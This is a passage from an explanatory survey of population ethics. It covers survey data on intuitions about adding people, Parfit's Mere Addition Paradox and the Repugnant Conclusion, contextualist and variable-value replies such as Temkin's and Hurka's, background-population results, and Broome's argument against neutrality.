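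People who think that good lives add value can easily explain why the mother should wait, because a life at 90 adds more value than a life at 60. So can those who agree with Parfit that existence can be good for someone, since by waiting she does the later child more good than she would have done the earlier one. But both views also imply that she has a reason to have the child at 60 if the only alternative is no child, which neutrality denies. Broome later argued against neutrality using choices between no child, a child and a happier child. *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People* (Frick 2014) defends the procreation asymmetry by appealing to reasons that apply only if a person will exist.

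### Surveys of ordinary judgement

Broome called neutrality our most common intuition about population, and said he shared it. Surveys suggest that it may be less common than he thought. In a 2019 study, the economist Dean Spears asked people whether, when a couple is considering another child, it is morally relevant that the child's life would be full of happiness, or that it would be full of suffering. Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, report that nearly 75% of Spears's participants thought both were relevant, while only 15% thought the suffering was relevant and the happiness was not.

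Caviola and colleagues asked more directly how good or bad an extra person would be. In one experiment, 157 Americans imagined a world of a million people whose lives were neither happy nor unhappy overall. They rated how adding one person would change it, from 1 (much worse) through 4 (equally good) to 7 (much better). The average rating was 5.06 for an extremely happy person and 3.08 for an extremely unhappy one, so participants thought the happy person improved the world about as much as the unhappy person worsened it. They even gave a slightly positive rating, 4.23, to adding a person with a neutral life.

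A second experiment, with 369 Americans, varied the size of the starting population. Each participant considered either an empty world or one containing 10 billion people with neutral lives. The average ratings were:

| Starting population | Happy person added | Unhappy person added | Neutral person added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5.64 | 2.38 | 4.25 |
| 10 billion | 4.74 | 3.14 | 4.04 |

The ratings were again symmetrical, but a happy person improved the full world less than half as much as the empty one. People may value an extra life less when many others exist. The researchers suggest that people may instead care about average wellbeing. In an empty world the newcomer's happiness is the average, whereas among 10 billion people one newcomer hardly changes it. Since everyone already there had a neutral life, the experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

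MacAskill reported the symmetrical ratings in *What We Owe the Future*, but other experiments in the same research found that people gave suffering more weight than happiness. In one, 474 people were split into two groups. The first group considered a world in which some people always felt as if they were falling in love and the rest as if they were being tortured. On average, they said that about 76% of people had to be happy for the world to be better than no world. The second group considered a world in which everyone felt both ways at different times, and said on average that people had to be happy about 75% of the time. Both groups may have thought torture more intense than love, but the averages were still about 62% and 60% when 278 other participants, again in two groups, were told that the happiness and unhappiness were mild and equally intense. The most common answer in both of these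 groups was 51%, so many participants weighed the two almost equally.

A further experiment, with 789 people, offered a choice similar to Smart's choice between two universes. Participants compared civilisations that differed only in size, on a scale from 1 (strongly prefer the smaller) to 7 (strongly prefer the larger). When everyone was happy, they preferred 10,000 people to 1,000, with an average of 5.12, but slightly preferred 1 billion to 10 billion, with an average of 3.71. When everyone was unhappy, they preferred the smaller population, and more strongly as the numbers rose, with the average falling from 3.04 to 2.32. The instructions ruled out overcrowding, but some participants worried about it anyway, which may partly explain the reluctance to have 10 billion happy people.

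The wording of the question also made a large difference. In a pilot study, 101 people rated using a machine to create a person, from 1 (extremely bad) to 7 (extremely good). On average, they rated creating a happy person 4.4, barely above the midpoint, and creating an unhappy person 1.4. The researchers attributed this to the machine or to the idea of pushing a button. It may also matter that the pilot asked about an act, while the main experiments asked which world was better. People can think that a world would be better with another happy person in it and still see little reason to create one. Narveson and McMahan were writing about reasons for action, so the pilot is closer to their question in that respect, and its results are close to the procreation asymmetry. In the main experiments, the average ratings count against neutrality as a general description of what people think about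 which world is better, though many participants could have answered 4 even with an average of 4.74.

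## From 1982: value that depends on the alternatives

Neutrality implies the same verdict on every good life. In 1982 Derek Parfit published a puzzle he called the Mere Addition Paradox. Mere addition means adding people with good lives while affecting nobody else. The puzzle has led some philosophers to doubt that any fixed verdict is possible. They think that whether extra people make an outcome worse can depend on which other outcomes are available.

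### Three worlds

Parfit, in *Acts and Outcomes* (1996), describes three possible states of the world. He gives no figures, but these fit his description:

| World | Lifetime wellbeing | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 billion people at 80 | 800 billion | 80 |
| A+ | the same 10 billion at 80, and 10 billion more at 40 | 1,200 billion | 60 |
| B | the 20 billion people of A+, all at 65 | 1,300 billion | 65 |

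Parfit thought most people would make three judgements about them:

1. B is worse than A. It has twice as many people, and all of them are worse off than anyone in A.
2. A+ is not worse than A. The extra people have good lives, and nobody else loses anything.
3. B is better than A+. It has a higher total, a higher average and no inequality. The worse-off half gain 25 each, while the better-off half lose only 15.

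These judgements cannot all be true if "better than" is transitive, meaning that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then X is better than Z. The first judgement is that A is better than B, and the third is that B is better than A+. Together they imply that A is better than A+, which contradicts the second judgement.

Parfit thought the second and third judgements were the hardest to give up, which leaves the first. Giving it up may seem acceptable after one round, since life at 65 is still good, but the same two steps can be repeated. Suppose each round doubles the population by adding people at half the current level, and everyone then shares equally at 13/16 of that level, as in the move from A to B. After 25 rounds, the result is world Z, with about 336 quadrillion people, each with a wellbeing of less than half a point. If every round is an improvement, Z is better than A,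 which is the Repugnant Conclusion. This argument reaches it without assuming the total view, which implies it directly.

The second and third judgements rule out B's being worse than A, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* points out, they show that B is better only if A and A+ are comparable. Another version of Parfit's argument avoids this small gap by comparing A+ with a world containing only its better-off 10 billion people, at 70 instead of 80. That world is surely worse than A+, because everyone in it is worse off and 10 billion good lives are missing. Since B is better than A+, B, with its larger population and lower quality of life, must also be better than the world of 10 billion people at 70.

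Some theories avoid the conflict by denying the second judgement. The average view denies it because A+ lowers the average from 80 to 60, and some theories that make a life's value depend on population size also reject it. Some philosophers have instead tried to keep all three judgements by examining what "better" means in each.

### Inequality that matters in only some comparisons

Larry Temkin proposed in 1987 that the inequality in A+ matters when we compare A+ with B but not when we compare it with A. The inequality seems harmless next to A, since the worse-off people would otherwise not exist and nobody else has lost anything, but it looks like a serious flaw next to B, because the same 20 billion people could have had equal lives and more total wellbeing. Temkin calls value of this kind essentially comparative, meaning that how good an outcome is can depend on what we compare it with.

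Fixed scores cannot produce this pattern. If A scores 80 and B scores 65, A+ would have to score at least 80 to be no worse than A but below 65 to be worse than B. If its score can change with the comparison, A+ could score 80 when compared with A and 60 when compared with B, and all three judgements would hold. Muñoz (2022), in *The Many, the Few, and the Nature of Value*, examines scores of this kind in a different dispute, about whether it is better to save a larger group of people than a smaller one.

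Weber (2007), in *Is equality essentially comparative?*, argues that we should reject Temkin's account of equality, and with it his argument against transitivity. Dancy, in *Essentially Comparative Concepts*, questions whether Temkin reported Parfit correctly. Parfit had said that the inequality in A+ was a bad feature but did not make A+ worse than A. But a bad feature that counts equally in every comparison would not let us keep all three judgements, because A+ would then have a single value.

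### What happens to transitivity

Temkin concluded that "better than" is not transitive, which removes the contradiction. *Normative Conditional Reasoning as a Fragment of HOL* (2023) describes a computer encoding of the paradox in which a search program found the judgements consistent without transitivity. Whether Temkin's idea requires giving up transitivity depends on what "compared with" means.

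On one reading, only the two outcomes being compared matter. Handfield, in *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity*, illustrates how such a rule can produce a circle. Suppose the taller of two people wins if they differ by at least two inches, and otherwise the heavier one wins. Ann is 70 inches tall and weighs 180 pounds, Ben is 71 inches and 170 pounds, and Cal is 72 inches and 160 pounds. Ann beats Ben and Ben beats Cal by being heavier, but Cal beats Ann by being two inches taller. Nobody's height or weight changes, but the circle arises because different facts decide different pairs. Muñoz (2022), in *Sources of transitivity*, likewise argues that transitivity can fail even when values never vary with context, provided they have several dimensions that do not simply add up.

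A circle like this is a serious problem for anyone who has to choose. Temkin thinks A+ could sometimes be strictly better than A. In those cases, since A is better than B and B is better than A+, whatever we choose, something else is better. Nebel (2018) adds that the usual reasoning against transitivity would allow a good outcome to be worse than one that is not good.

On the other reading, "better" is relative to the whole set of available options. Temkin's judgements then become:

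- if only A and B are possible, A is better than B;
- if only A+ and B are possible, B is better than A+;
- if only A and A+ are possible, A+ is no worse than A.

No single set of options contains a circle. Handfield points out that transitivity can still hold within every set, and when it does, at least one option is not worse than any other. But we can no longer carry a verdict from one set to another. If apples are better than bananas in one choice, and bananas are better than carrots in a second, we cannot infer how apples compare with carrots in a third. Handfield regards this as a real limitation, but a much smaller loss than losing transitivity itself.

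Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2023) argue in *The case for comparability* that transitivity is part of the logic of comparative words. It sounds contradictory to say that the soup is better than the salad and the salad better than the dessert, but the soup is not better than the dessert. This doesn't depend on anything about food or value, because the same inference works with a made-up word. If John is "glofer" than Mary and Mary is glofer than Fred, we can tell that John is glofer than Fred without knowing what "glof" means.

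Their rule applies only when the words keep the same meaning throughout. A $6 coffee can be expensive while a $7 sandwich is not, because the coffee is expensive for a coffee and the sandwich is not expensive for a sandwich. Similarly, if "better" is relative to a set of options, Temkin's three judgements use it in three different ways, so they are not a counterexample. Dorr and colleagues do not answer Temkin's arguments in detail, and say only that transitivity seems far more compelling to them than the alleged counterexamples. That counts against real circles of value, but contextualists about births can avoid those by accepting transitivity within each set of options.

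They still have to rank A, A+ and B when all three are possible. Handfield knows of no place where Temkin does so. Any transitive ranking will differ from at least one of the pairwise judgements. For example, if A is best and A+ is worst, the availability of B has made A+ worse than A.

### Making it better to do something worse

Rendall (2012), in *Mere Addition and the Separateness of Persons*, tried to explain how the availability of another option could have this effect. He thinks A+ is better than A as long as all the lives involved remain good enough. The problem arises later in the alphabetical sequence of worlds, at a threshold between the worlds he calls J and K, where sharing would reduce everyone to lives worth living but not well worth living.

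In his example, J contains one person, Robinson, who has an excellent life. J+ adds a million people who work in cold sweatshops and whose lives are barely worth living. In K, Robinson must work in the sweatshops too, and as a result everyone gets heating, a padded chair and a radio.

Rendall thinks J is better than K. Within each world everyone is equally well off, so he thinks we can compare the two worlds as one person would compare two possible lives, and most people would prefer 70 good years to 70 million years in a heated sweatshop. But he thinks K is better than J+. Once the million workers exist, their claims to a little comfort together outweigh Robinson's claim to keep his excellent life. Robinson's 70 good years don't make up for the workers' discomfort, because the workers don't get to live those years.

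It follows by transitivity that J+ is worse than J. Rendall explains that the inequality in J+ makes it better to move to K, which is worse than J. He compares this to a man who means to give a coin to charity, but on a whim promises his daughter chewing gum. The promise was bad because it made buying the gum his best option, although giving the coin away would have done more good. Rendall similarly advises parents to stop with the children they have if they could have another only by favouring their firstborn or by neglecting all their children equally. If K is impossible, however, he sees nothing wrong with creating the million workers.

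The comparison with the promise works best when one choice leads to another. If people create J+ and then feel bound to move to K, they would have done better to stay at J. But Rendall agrees that J+ would be no worse than J if K were impossible, and if people choose J+ and stay there, it contains the same lives as it would in that case. His argument therefore gives a good reason not to choose J+ when doing so would lead to K, but a weaker reason to think that J+ is itself a worse world.

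Rendall dropped the proposal in the version he published in 2015. There he accepts that J+ is at least as good as J, that K is better than J+, and that J is better than K, and he says he has explained the paradox without solving it. He also considers an objection to the claim that J is better than K. The lives in K might differ from those in J by only one pricked thumb each, and it is hard to believe that this could make one life in J better than any number in K. He answers that the boundary of a good enough life is vague. One chocolate bar never seems to make a dieter fat, but the dieter should still stop while clearly thin. This is sensible advice about where to stop, but the huge difference in value between nearly identical lives remains hard to believe.

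Johann Frick also explores context-dependent value in "Context-Dependent Betterness and the Mere Addition Paradox", a chapter of *Ethics and Existence* (2022), a collection in Parfit's honour. His theory in *Conditional Reasons and the Procreation Asymmetry* (2020) is that reasons to give people wellbeing are conditional on their existence. This would favour B over A+, which contain the same people, without favouring A+ over A.

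If a ranking depends on which options are available, the order in which they are compared can affect the choice. Suppose that only A is acceptable when A, A+ and B are all possible, but that A and A+ are both acceptable when B is not possible. One committee compares A+ with B and rejects A+, then compares B with A and rejects B, which leaves A. A second committee with the same options and values first compares A with B and rejects B, then compares A with A+ and finds both acceptable, so it might choose A+.

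A contextualist can reply that the second committee made a mistake, because B was still possible after the committee rejected it. Susumu Cato, in *Acyclic population ethics and menu-dependent relations*, suggests studying such rankings under a weaker requirement than independence of order, namely that an acceptable option must stay acceptable when other options are removed. The verdicts in the example meet this requirement, since A is also acceptable when A+ is the only alternative and when B is.

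### A couple with a third option

Contextualism is more appealing in Parfit's example of a woman who can either have a child with a mild handicap or have no child. He thinks we can plausibly say that she may do either, and that neither is the worse choice. Now suppose she has a third option, which is to have the same child without the handicap. It would be wrong to have the child with the handicap when she could easily prevent it, but it would still be permissible to have no child. Since Parfit holds that acting wrongly is worse than acting permissibly, having the child with the handicap is now a worse choice than having no child.

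Parfit's explanation is that if she has no child, there is nobody she has failed to help, but if she has one, she owes it to that child to prevent the handicap. This explanation would not apply to the mother who can wait, because by waiting she has a different child.

In the earlier example of a couple whose child would have a wellbeing of 60, or 90 after a harmless treatment, the advice would be:

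| Options | Acceptable choices |
|---|---|
| no child, or a child at 60 | either |
| no child, a child at 60, or the same child at 90 | no child, or the child at 90 |

This seems reasonable for a couple who are willing to use the treatment. But it also implies that, for a couple who refuse it, having the child at 60 is now a worse choice than having no child, even though that child's life would be the same as before.

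One way to avoid this is to deny that a wrong choice must be worse than every permissible one, as Muñoz suggests in discussing rescues. If an option is wrong because of how it compares with a better one, its wrongness need not affect how it compares with a third. On this view, the couple should use the treatment if they have a child, but having the child at 60 would still be no worse than having none. Muñoz admits that most writers on the subject disagree.

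Parfit's example concerns which choice is better, and he distinguishes this from which outcome is better. He says both relations are transitive, so long as choices are always compared relative to the same set of options. Similar reasoning can explain why nobody should choose A+ when B is available, since the people at 40 could have had 65, but it does not explain why anyone should choose A over B.

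The philosopher David Boonin-Vail had argued that choosing B could be wrong even if B were not a worse outcome. Parfit agreed that acts with better results can be wrong, for example when they violate a moral constraint. But he pointed out that there is no constraint against having more than two children. If everyone having four children would make the outcome better, it is hard to see why having four would be wrong. In *Population Paradoxes without Transitivity*, Gustaf Arrhenius argues that the paradoxes of population ethics also arise when we ask what people ought to do instead of which outcomes are better, and that we can prove them without assuming that "better than" is transitive.

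### Accepting the Repugnant Conclusion

Parfit hoped that someone would find a way to defend the judgement that B is worse than A. Michael Huemer argues in *In Defence of Repugnance* (2008) that we should give up that judgement. He says that the theories that avoid the Repugnant Conclusion all have consequences even harder to believe, and that several biases may distort our intuitions about the conclusion.

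In 2021, 29 philosophers, economists and demographers published a joint statement in the journal *Utilitas*. Spears (2021), one of the signatories, quotes its main claim, that the fact that an approach to population ethics implies the Repugnant Conclusion "is not sufficient to conclude that the approach is inadequate". Some signatories thought the conclusion was true, some were unsure but thought it would not matter much if it were, and others thought it made no sense.

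Several readers objected that philosophers should settle such questions by argument, not by collecting signatures. One asked how anyone could know that 30 equally prominent scholars did not disagree. Spears replied that the statement took a substantive position, and that joint statements about method are common in other fields. The signatures show that rejecting a theory for this reason alone is controversial among specialists, but they are not much evidence about whether Z is better than A.

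The paradox gives people who accept that B is better than A no reason to make the value of a birth depend on the alternatives. They can hold that mere addition is harmless, that sharing is an improvement, and that "better" is transitive across every set of options. But they must also accept that 336 quadrillion lives at less than half a point each would be better than 10 billion at 80.

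## From 1983: value that depends on how many others live

Another way to avoid ranking Z above A is to let the value of an extra life depend on who else exists. The average view is the simplest version. On this view, adding a life at 60 that affects nobody else makes a world of ten people at 80 worse, but it improves a world of ten people at 40 by raising the average to 41.8.

The average view avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, since people at half a point each have an average of half a point however many there are. But on this view the number of people has no value in itself, which is hard to accept when the population is tiny. Sider (1991), in *Might Theory X Be a Theory of Diminishing Marginal Value?*, uses an example from Parfit in which Adam and Eve are the only people in the world, each with a wellbeing of 100. They could create a hundred people at 99 without becoming worse off themselves.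 The average would fall to about 99, so on the average view they would make the world worse. Sider thinks it surely would not be wrong to create these people just because they would be slightly below average.

### Hurka's compromise

The total view has problems with huge populations, and the average view with tiny ones. In *Value and population size*, Hurka (1983) proposed principles that work like the total view when few people exist and like the average view when many do. Hurka thought many people already believe that population growth has more value when the population is small than when it is large, even apart from its effects on existing people.

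According to Grill (2015), Hurka begins his article by noting that Leibniz, Kant and Aquinas all seem to have valued the preservation of animal species. People go to great lengths to save the last few members of an endangered species simply because so few are left, and Hurka suggests that something similar may be true of human beings. The comparison is imperfect, since the last few pandas may matter so much because the species would die with them, not because each panda's life is worth more when pandas are rare.

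Hurka's simpler principle has the form:

V = average wellbeing × g(n)

Here n is the number of people who ever live. The factor g(n) rises with n, but more and more slowly, and never passes a fixed ceiling. A more general version also adjusts the average, so that a one-point gain can count for more at some levels than at others.

One simple example is V = average × (1 − 0.5^n). A single person at 80 gives V = 80 × 0.5 = 40. Adding a second person at 60 lowers the average to 70 but raises the size factor to 0.75, so V rises to 52.5. With ten people at 80, the size factor is already 0.999. An eleventh person can hardly raise it any further, so the fall in the average decides the matter and V drops from 79.9 to 78.1. The table shows where the verdict changes:

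| Existing people, all at 80 | V before | V after adding a life at 60 | Wellbeing above which an extra life raises V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 52.5 | 26.7 |
| 2 | 60 | 64.2 | 45.7 |
| 3 | 70 | 70.3 | 58.7 |
| 4 | 75 | 73.6 | 67.1 |
| 10 | 79.9 | 78.1 | 79.6 |

Adding the life at 60 improves a world of three people but not a world of four. As the population grows, the level a new life must exceed to improve the world rises towards the average of everyone else. The level rises implausibly fast in this example, but replacing 0.5 with a number very close to 1 would spread the same change over billions of people.

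The ceiling on g blocks the Repugnant Conclusion. Ten people at welfare level 80 have a V of 79.9, while a population at level 1 can never have a V above 1, however large it is.

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng studied a similar theory. Parfit had hoped to find a theory, which he called "Theory X", that would solve the problems of population ethics. In *What Should We Do About Future Generations?*, Ng (1989) showed that no theory can meet all of Parfit's requirements for it, because accepting the steps from A to A+ and from A+ to B leads to the Repugnant Conclusion.

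Ng's substitute, Theory X′, drops the claim about mere addition. It multiplies total wellbeing by a factor that shrinks as the population grows, which is equivalent to Hurka's simpler principle. But Ng did not recommend it for impartial judgements. Ng found the case for the Repugnant Conclusion compelling and favoured the total view, while allowing people to be partial when their own interests are at stake.

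### Ancient Egyptians

Because n covers everyone who ever lives, the value of a birth today can depend on people who died thousands of years ago. Sider presents a case, adapted from the philosopher James Hudson and from Parfit, in which someone can create a hermit who would have a good life and never affect anybody. In the example above, a hermit at 60 would lower the value of a world of ten people at 80. If ninety ancient Egyptians had also lived, with a wellbeing of 20 each, the hermit would raise V from 26 to 26.3. If the Egyptians' wellbeing had been 90 each, the hermit would lower V from 89 to 88.7.

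Sider calls it absurd that the rightness of creating the hermit should depend on how well the Egyptians lived. Hurka was willing to accept that adding a good life sometimes makes the world worse. But anyone who accepts this must also accept that adding the same life would make the world better if there had been enough wretched lives in the distant past.

Theories with this consequence violate separability, because their verdict on a choice depends on people the choice doesn't affect. On Hurka's principle, the hermit's contribution depends on the number and average wellbeing of all other people, including those nobody can now help or harm.

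A defender can answer that the value of a whole history may depend on how its parts fit together, as Moore held about organic wholes. That makes the view coherent, but it doesn't make it easier to believe that whether a couple should have a child depends on facts about ancient Egypt.

One alternative is to count only the people whom a choice could still affect. In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, Christian Tarsney and Teruji Thomas object that this can put people with the same values in conflict. Suppose Alice chooses first and Bob later, and each wants the highest average welfare among people who live after their own choice. Alice can create one person at 0, who will die before Bob chooses, or one person at −1, who will live after he chooses. Bob can then create three people at 5 or one person at 6.

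If Alice creates the person at 0, Bob will ignore that person and create the one at 6, giving Alice an average of 3. If she creates the person at −1, Bob will count that person and create the three people at 5, because that gives him an average of 3.5, while one person at 6 would give him 2.5. Alice also gets 3.5, so she prefers to create the miserable person. Yet both would prefer the person at 0 followed by the three at 5, which averages 3.75 by her count and 5 by his.

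### Miserable lives instead of good ones

Views based on average wellbeing can also favour creating people whose lives are not worth living. Suppose ten people have a wellbeing of 80 each, and the only options are to add one person at −60 or twenty people at 60. Adding the one person brings the average to 67.3, while adding the twenty brings it to 66.7. The average view therefore ranks adding the miserable person higher, and so does V = average × (1 − 0.5^n). Philosophers call this the Sadistic Conclusion. It arises because one very bad life lowers the average only by a limited amount, while adding enough good lives at 60 can bring the average arbitrarily close to 60.

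A better choice of formula would not solve the problem. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2021), in *Revisiting variable-value population principles*, consider a broad class of theories that rank populations in which everyone is equally well off by the rule:

V = g(n) × (wellbeing − reference level)

Hurka's principles of this form have a reference level of zero. The theorem also requires that, when enough people share one level of wellbeing, a small group at other levels makes hardly any difference. Any theory in the class that meets this condition and avoids the Repugnant Conclusion implies the Sadistic Conclusion.

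Sider had already constructed a theory, which he called geometrism, that avoids both. It ranks people with good lives from best off to worst off, and counts the first person's wellbeing in full, the second's divided by r, the third's divided by r², and so on, where r is greater than 1. It does the same for bad lives, starting with the worst, and adds the two sums. When r = 2 and everyone has the same wellbeing, the result is exactly twice the V in the earlier formula. But under geometrism, adding a good life always improves the world. The eleventh person at 60, who lowered V, raises the geometric sum by about 0.06.

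Geometrism escapes Bossert and colleagues' theorem because a single person who is far better off than everyone else keeps a large weight, however many others there are. The same weighting strongly favours inequality. Greaves gives the example of Jim at 100 and Bob at 20. With r = 2, their combined value is 100 + 10 = 110. If they shared equally, each would have 60, and the value would fall to 60 + 30 = 90. Even if sharing raised them both to 65, the value would be only 97.5, so geometrism implies the unequal arrangement is better.

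Sider admits that the Egyptians also matter under geometrism when the choice involves two hermits. With r = 2 and nobody else, hermits at 65 and 40 are better than hermits at 70 and 20, by 85 to 80. If ten Egyptians lived at 60, they come between the two hermits in the line, so the worse-off hermit's wellbeing counts for almost nothing and the pair at 70 and 20 is better. Sider did not endorse geometrism and used it only to show that a compromise between the total and average views can allow every mere addition.

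### What happens with enough strangers

The real past contains far more than ninety Egyptians. Tarsney and Thomas use "background population" to mean the people and animals whose existence doesn't depend on what we choose. They prove that when this population is large enough, the average view and many others like it start to rank options as a separable theory would.

For the average view, the reason is simple arithmetic. Suppose the background population has m members with an average wellbeing of c, and a choice adds k people with wellbeing w₁ to wₖ. Then:

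change in average = [(w₁ − c) + … + (wₖ − c)] / (m + k)

When m is far larger than k, the denominator is almost the same for every option, so the option with the largest numerator ranks highest. In effect, each new person counts for the amount by which their wellbeing exceeds c, and the background average serves as the neutral level.

Suppose we can add either 1,000 people with a welfare of 50 each or ten people with a welfare of 80 each. If nobody else exists, the average view favours adding the ten. Now suppose other people exist, with an average welfare of 20. The 1,000 exceed that average by 30,000 points in total, and the ten by only 600. With ten people in the background, adding the smaller group still gives a slightly higher average, 50.0 against 49.7. With eleven, adding the larger group gives the higher average, 49.7 against 48.6, and the same is true of every larger background population.

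Tarsney and Thomas prove the same result for Hurka's views. Once the population is huge, g has almost reached its ceiling and only the average matters. There is no general answer to how large the background population must be, because g can be chosen to rise nearly in proportion to population up to any size. With a large enough background population, many theories that value equality also rank options by adding up a separate figure for each person, but they give extra weight to the worse off.

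An exception is a theory that ranks people from worst off to best off and gives each person a fixed fraction of the weight of the person before. When the background population is large, this theory can imply that adding one superb life, slightly worse than the best existing lives, is so bad that adding any number of even better lives could not make up for it. Tarsney and Thomas call this the Snobbish Conclusion, which seems crazy to them.

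The size of the real background population depends mostly on whether animals count. About 100 billion humans have ever lived, compared with fewer than 10 billion now. Tarsney and Thomas assume that there have been at least 100 billion wild mammals at any time since the dinosaurs died out 66 million years ago, and that a tenth of them died each year. That gives about 660 quadrillion past mammals. A similar calculation for all vertebrates gives about 500 quintillion over 500 million years.

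Most of these animals had short lives, and many died in infancy, so their average lifetime wellbeing was probably close to zero and perhaps slightly negative. If so, someone who holds the average view should count the birth of a child with a lifetime wellbeing of 60 as adding about 60 points, the same as on the total view. If most of the background population instead belongs to advanced civilisations elsewhere in the universe, nobody knows whether the average is high or low.

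The background also affects how much it matters that future people exist at all. Tarsney and Thomas imagine a 50% risk of a catastrophe that would prevent 100 quadrillion future lives at a wellbeing of 2. That is roughly the number of people who would live if today's population lasted another billion years. The 10 billion people alive now have a wellbeing of 1, and the background average is zero. Their results imply that, on the average view, cutting the risk by one in a billion would justify these losses to the present generation:

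| Background population | Acceptable loss of present wellbeing |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0000002% |
| 10 trillion | 0.0004% |
| 100 quintillion | 2% |

The total view gives 2% in all three cases. With the largest background, the average view agrees with it almost exactly.

One reply is that a mouse should count for less than a person when measuring population size. Tarsney and Thomas answer that weighting mammals by lifespan and number of cortical neurons still leaves a background equivalent to about 10 trillion people, a thousand times the number alive today. Excluding animals altogether would shrink the background, but past humans still outnumber living ones by more than ten to one. The level that a new life must exceed would then be close to the average wellbeing of past humans, which nobody knows, and whether a birth today is good would again depend partly on how well ancient Egyptians lived.

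A large background population also revives versions of the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions, the two results that make compromise theories attractive or unattractive. If the background average is zero, adding enough lives barely worth living is better than adding any given number of excellent ones. If the average is positive, adding good lives that fall below it can be worse than adding miserable ones. Tarsney and Thomas find these results nearly as hard to accept as the original conclusions. They add that the average view implies both results, in different circumstances, whereas a theory that adds up a figure for each person implies only one of the original conclusions.

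### A professor among 10 trillion people

Hurka's views also run into difficulty without any appeal to animals or aliens. Spears and Stefánsson (2021), in *Calibrating variable-value population ethics*, ask what shape g must have if these views are to give sensible verdicts about the actual world. They make two assumptions:

- Adding someone whose life is excellent by today's standards, such as a professor in a rich country, does not make the world worse. They place the professor at the 97.5th percentile of current wellbeing.
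- Humanity has a long and prosperous future, so that the average over all of history will be higher than the professor's wellbeing.

Together these mean that the professor lowers the average but does no harm. So the size factor g must still rise fast enough to make up for the fall in the average, even when the population is enormous.

The argument can start from any level at which one is confident that an extra life does no harm, and the professor's may be higher than necessary. Call that level 1, and suppose that 10 trillion people will ever live, with an average of 100. If one more life at 1 does not make things worse, then:

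[(100 × 10 trillion + 1) / (10 trillion + 1)] × g(10 trillion + 1) ≥ 100 × g(10 trillion)

For this to hold, the extra person must raise g by at least 99% of what a proportional increase would give. Because g rises more slowly as the population grows, each earlier person must have raised it by at least as much. So g at 10 billion people can be at most about 1.1% of its value at 10 trillion.

It follows that 10 trillion lives at any positive level are better than 10 billion lives that are 90 times as good. For example, 10 trillion lives barely worth living, say at 1 point on the scale used for A and Z, are better than 10 billion lives at 90. Spears and Stefánsson round the multiple up to 100. The multiple falls to just under 10 if the average over history is only ten times the level of the extra life, and to just under 2 if the average is only twice that level.

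The force of the argument depends heavily on how many times better the lives in the smaller population are. Preferring 10 trillion lives barely worth living to 10 billion lives twice as good is not repugnant, because the better lives are also barely worth living. The conclusion becomes troubling only for someone who thinks that future lives will be many times better than some life that could be added today without doing harm.

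Spears and Stefánsson also work through particular formulas, such as V = average × n^α, where α is between 0 and 1. If 2 trillion people will ever live and their average wellbeing is three times the professor's, α must be at least 0.67. About 31.7 million people at a wellbeing of 0.1 are then better than 1,000 people at 100. If the average is five times the professor's, α must be at least 0.8, and 5.6 million people at 0.1 are enough to be better than the same 1,000. On the total view, just over 1 million are enough.

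Hurka could reject this formula because n^α is unbounded. Bossert and colleagues note that theories of this type avoid the Repugnant Conclusion only if the size factor is bounded. But the general argument also applies to bounded factors.

They also examine the theory that gives less weight to people higher in the ranking. About 182 million living people are better off than the professor, and adding the professor slightly reduces the weight of each. Even if those people are at most 0.01% better off, the addition is harmless only if each person's weight is at least 0.99999995 times that of the person ranked just below. With weights this close to equal, a population of about 1.03 million people at 0.01 is better than one of 100 people at 100, compared with just over a million under the total view.

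A defender of Hurka can point out that none of this is the Repugnant Conclusion as Parfit stated it, which applies however many excellent lives there are. If g has a ceiling, a large enough population with excellent lives is better than every population with poor ones. Spears and Stefánsson answer that people who find the general conclusion repugnant should also object to particular cases of it. The excellent population may also have to be larger than any that will ever exist before it is better than every population with poor lives.

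The defender could instead deny that adding the professor is harmless. Hurka already accepted that good lives below the average can make a large world worse, and the professor's life is such a life if most people in history will live three times as well. Perhaps the addition seems harmless only because we compare the professor with people alive today. But about 97% of people alive now are worse off than the professor, so this reply implies that nearly every child born today makes the world worse, even if the child affects no one else.

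The future may also not be so good. If the average over all of history is below the professor's level, adding the professor raises it, and the argument places no limit on g. Counting past animals would have the same effect by bringing the average close to zero. But Tarsney and Thomas's result would then apply, and with a large enough background population, Hurka's principle ranks additions to the population almost exactly as the total view does.

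## From 1996: the case against neutrality, and its replies

The simplest version of neutrality is that adding a person with a good life leaves the world exactly as good as it would otherwise be. Broome (1996), in *The Welfare Economics of Population*, argued that this cannot be true at more than one level of wellbeing, although he found neutrality attractive and was trying to rescue it.

### At most one neutral level

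Suppose a couple could have no child, a child with a lifetime wellbeing of 50, or the same child at 70, and the choice affects nobody else. The argument runs:

1. If adding the child at 50 is worth exactly nothing, that outcome is as good as having no child.
2. If adding the child at 70 is also worth exactly nothing, that outcome is as good as having no child too.
3. Two outcomes that are each as good as a third are as good as each other, so the outcome with the child at 50 is as good as the outcome with the child at 70.
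4. But the outcome at 70 is better, because it is better for the child and no worse for anyone else.

At least one of the two additions must therefore make the world better or worse. The same reasoning applies to any pair of levels, so at most one level is neutral. Adding someone above that level makes the world better, and adding someone below it makes the world worse.

Broome also argued that there must be such a level, provided that for any two outcomes, either one is better or they are equally good. It is hard to believe that adding a person would make the world worse however good the life, or better however bad the life, so the effect must change at some quality of life. The argument assumes that at the point of change adding the person makes the world neither better nor worse, but equally good, instead of the effect jumping straight from worse to better.

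The proof doesn't determine the level, which may vary with context, as it does on the average view. A contextualist about births can therefore accept the proof, but it is inconsistent with the view that good lives are always worth exactly nothing.

Broome considered a way to leave the couple free to have no child while agreeing that having the child at 70 is better than having it at 50. The economist Partha Dasgupta had suggested that "better" is relative to a population, and that each population gives its own members more weight than outsiders. On this view, people choose in two stages. They first compare outcomes that contain the same people, counting everyone equally, which rules out having the child at 50. Those who already exist then compare the remaining outcomes. If they give no weight to people who might never exist, they rank having no child equal to having the child at 70.

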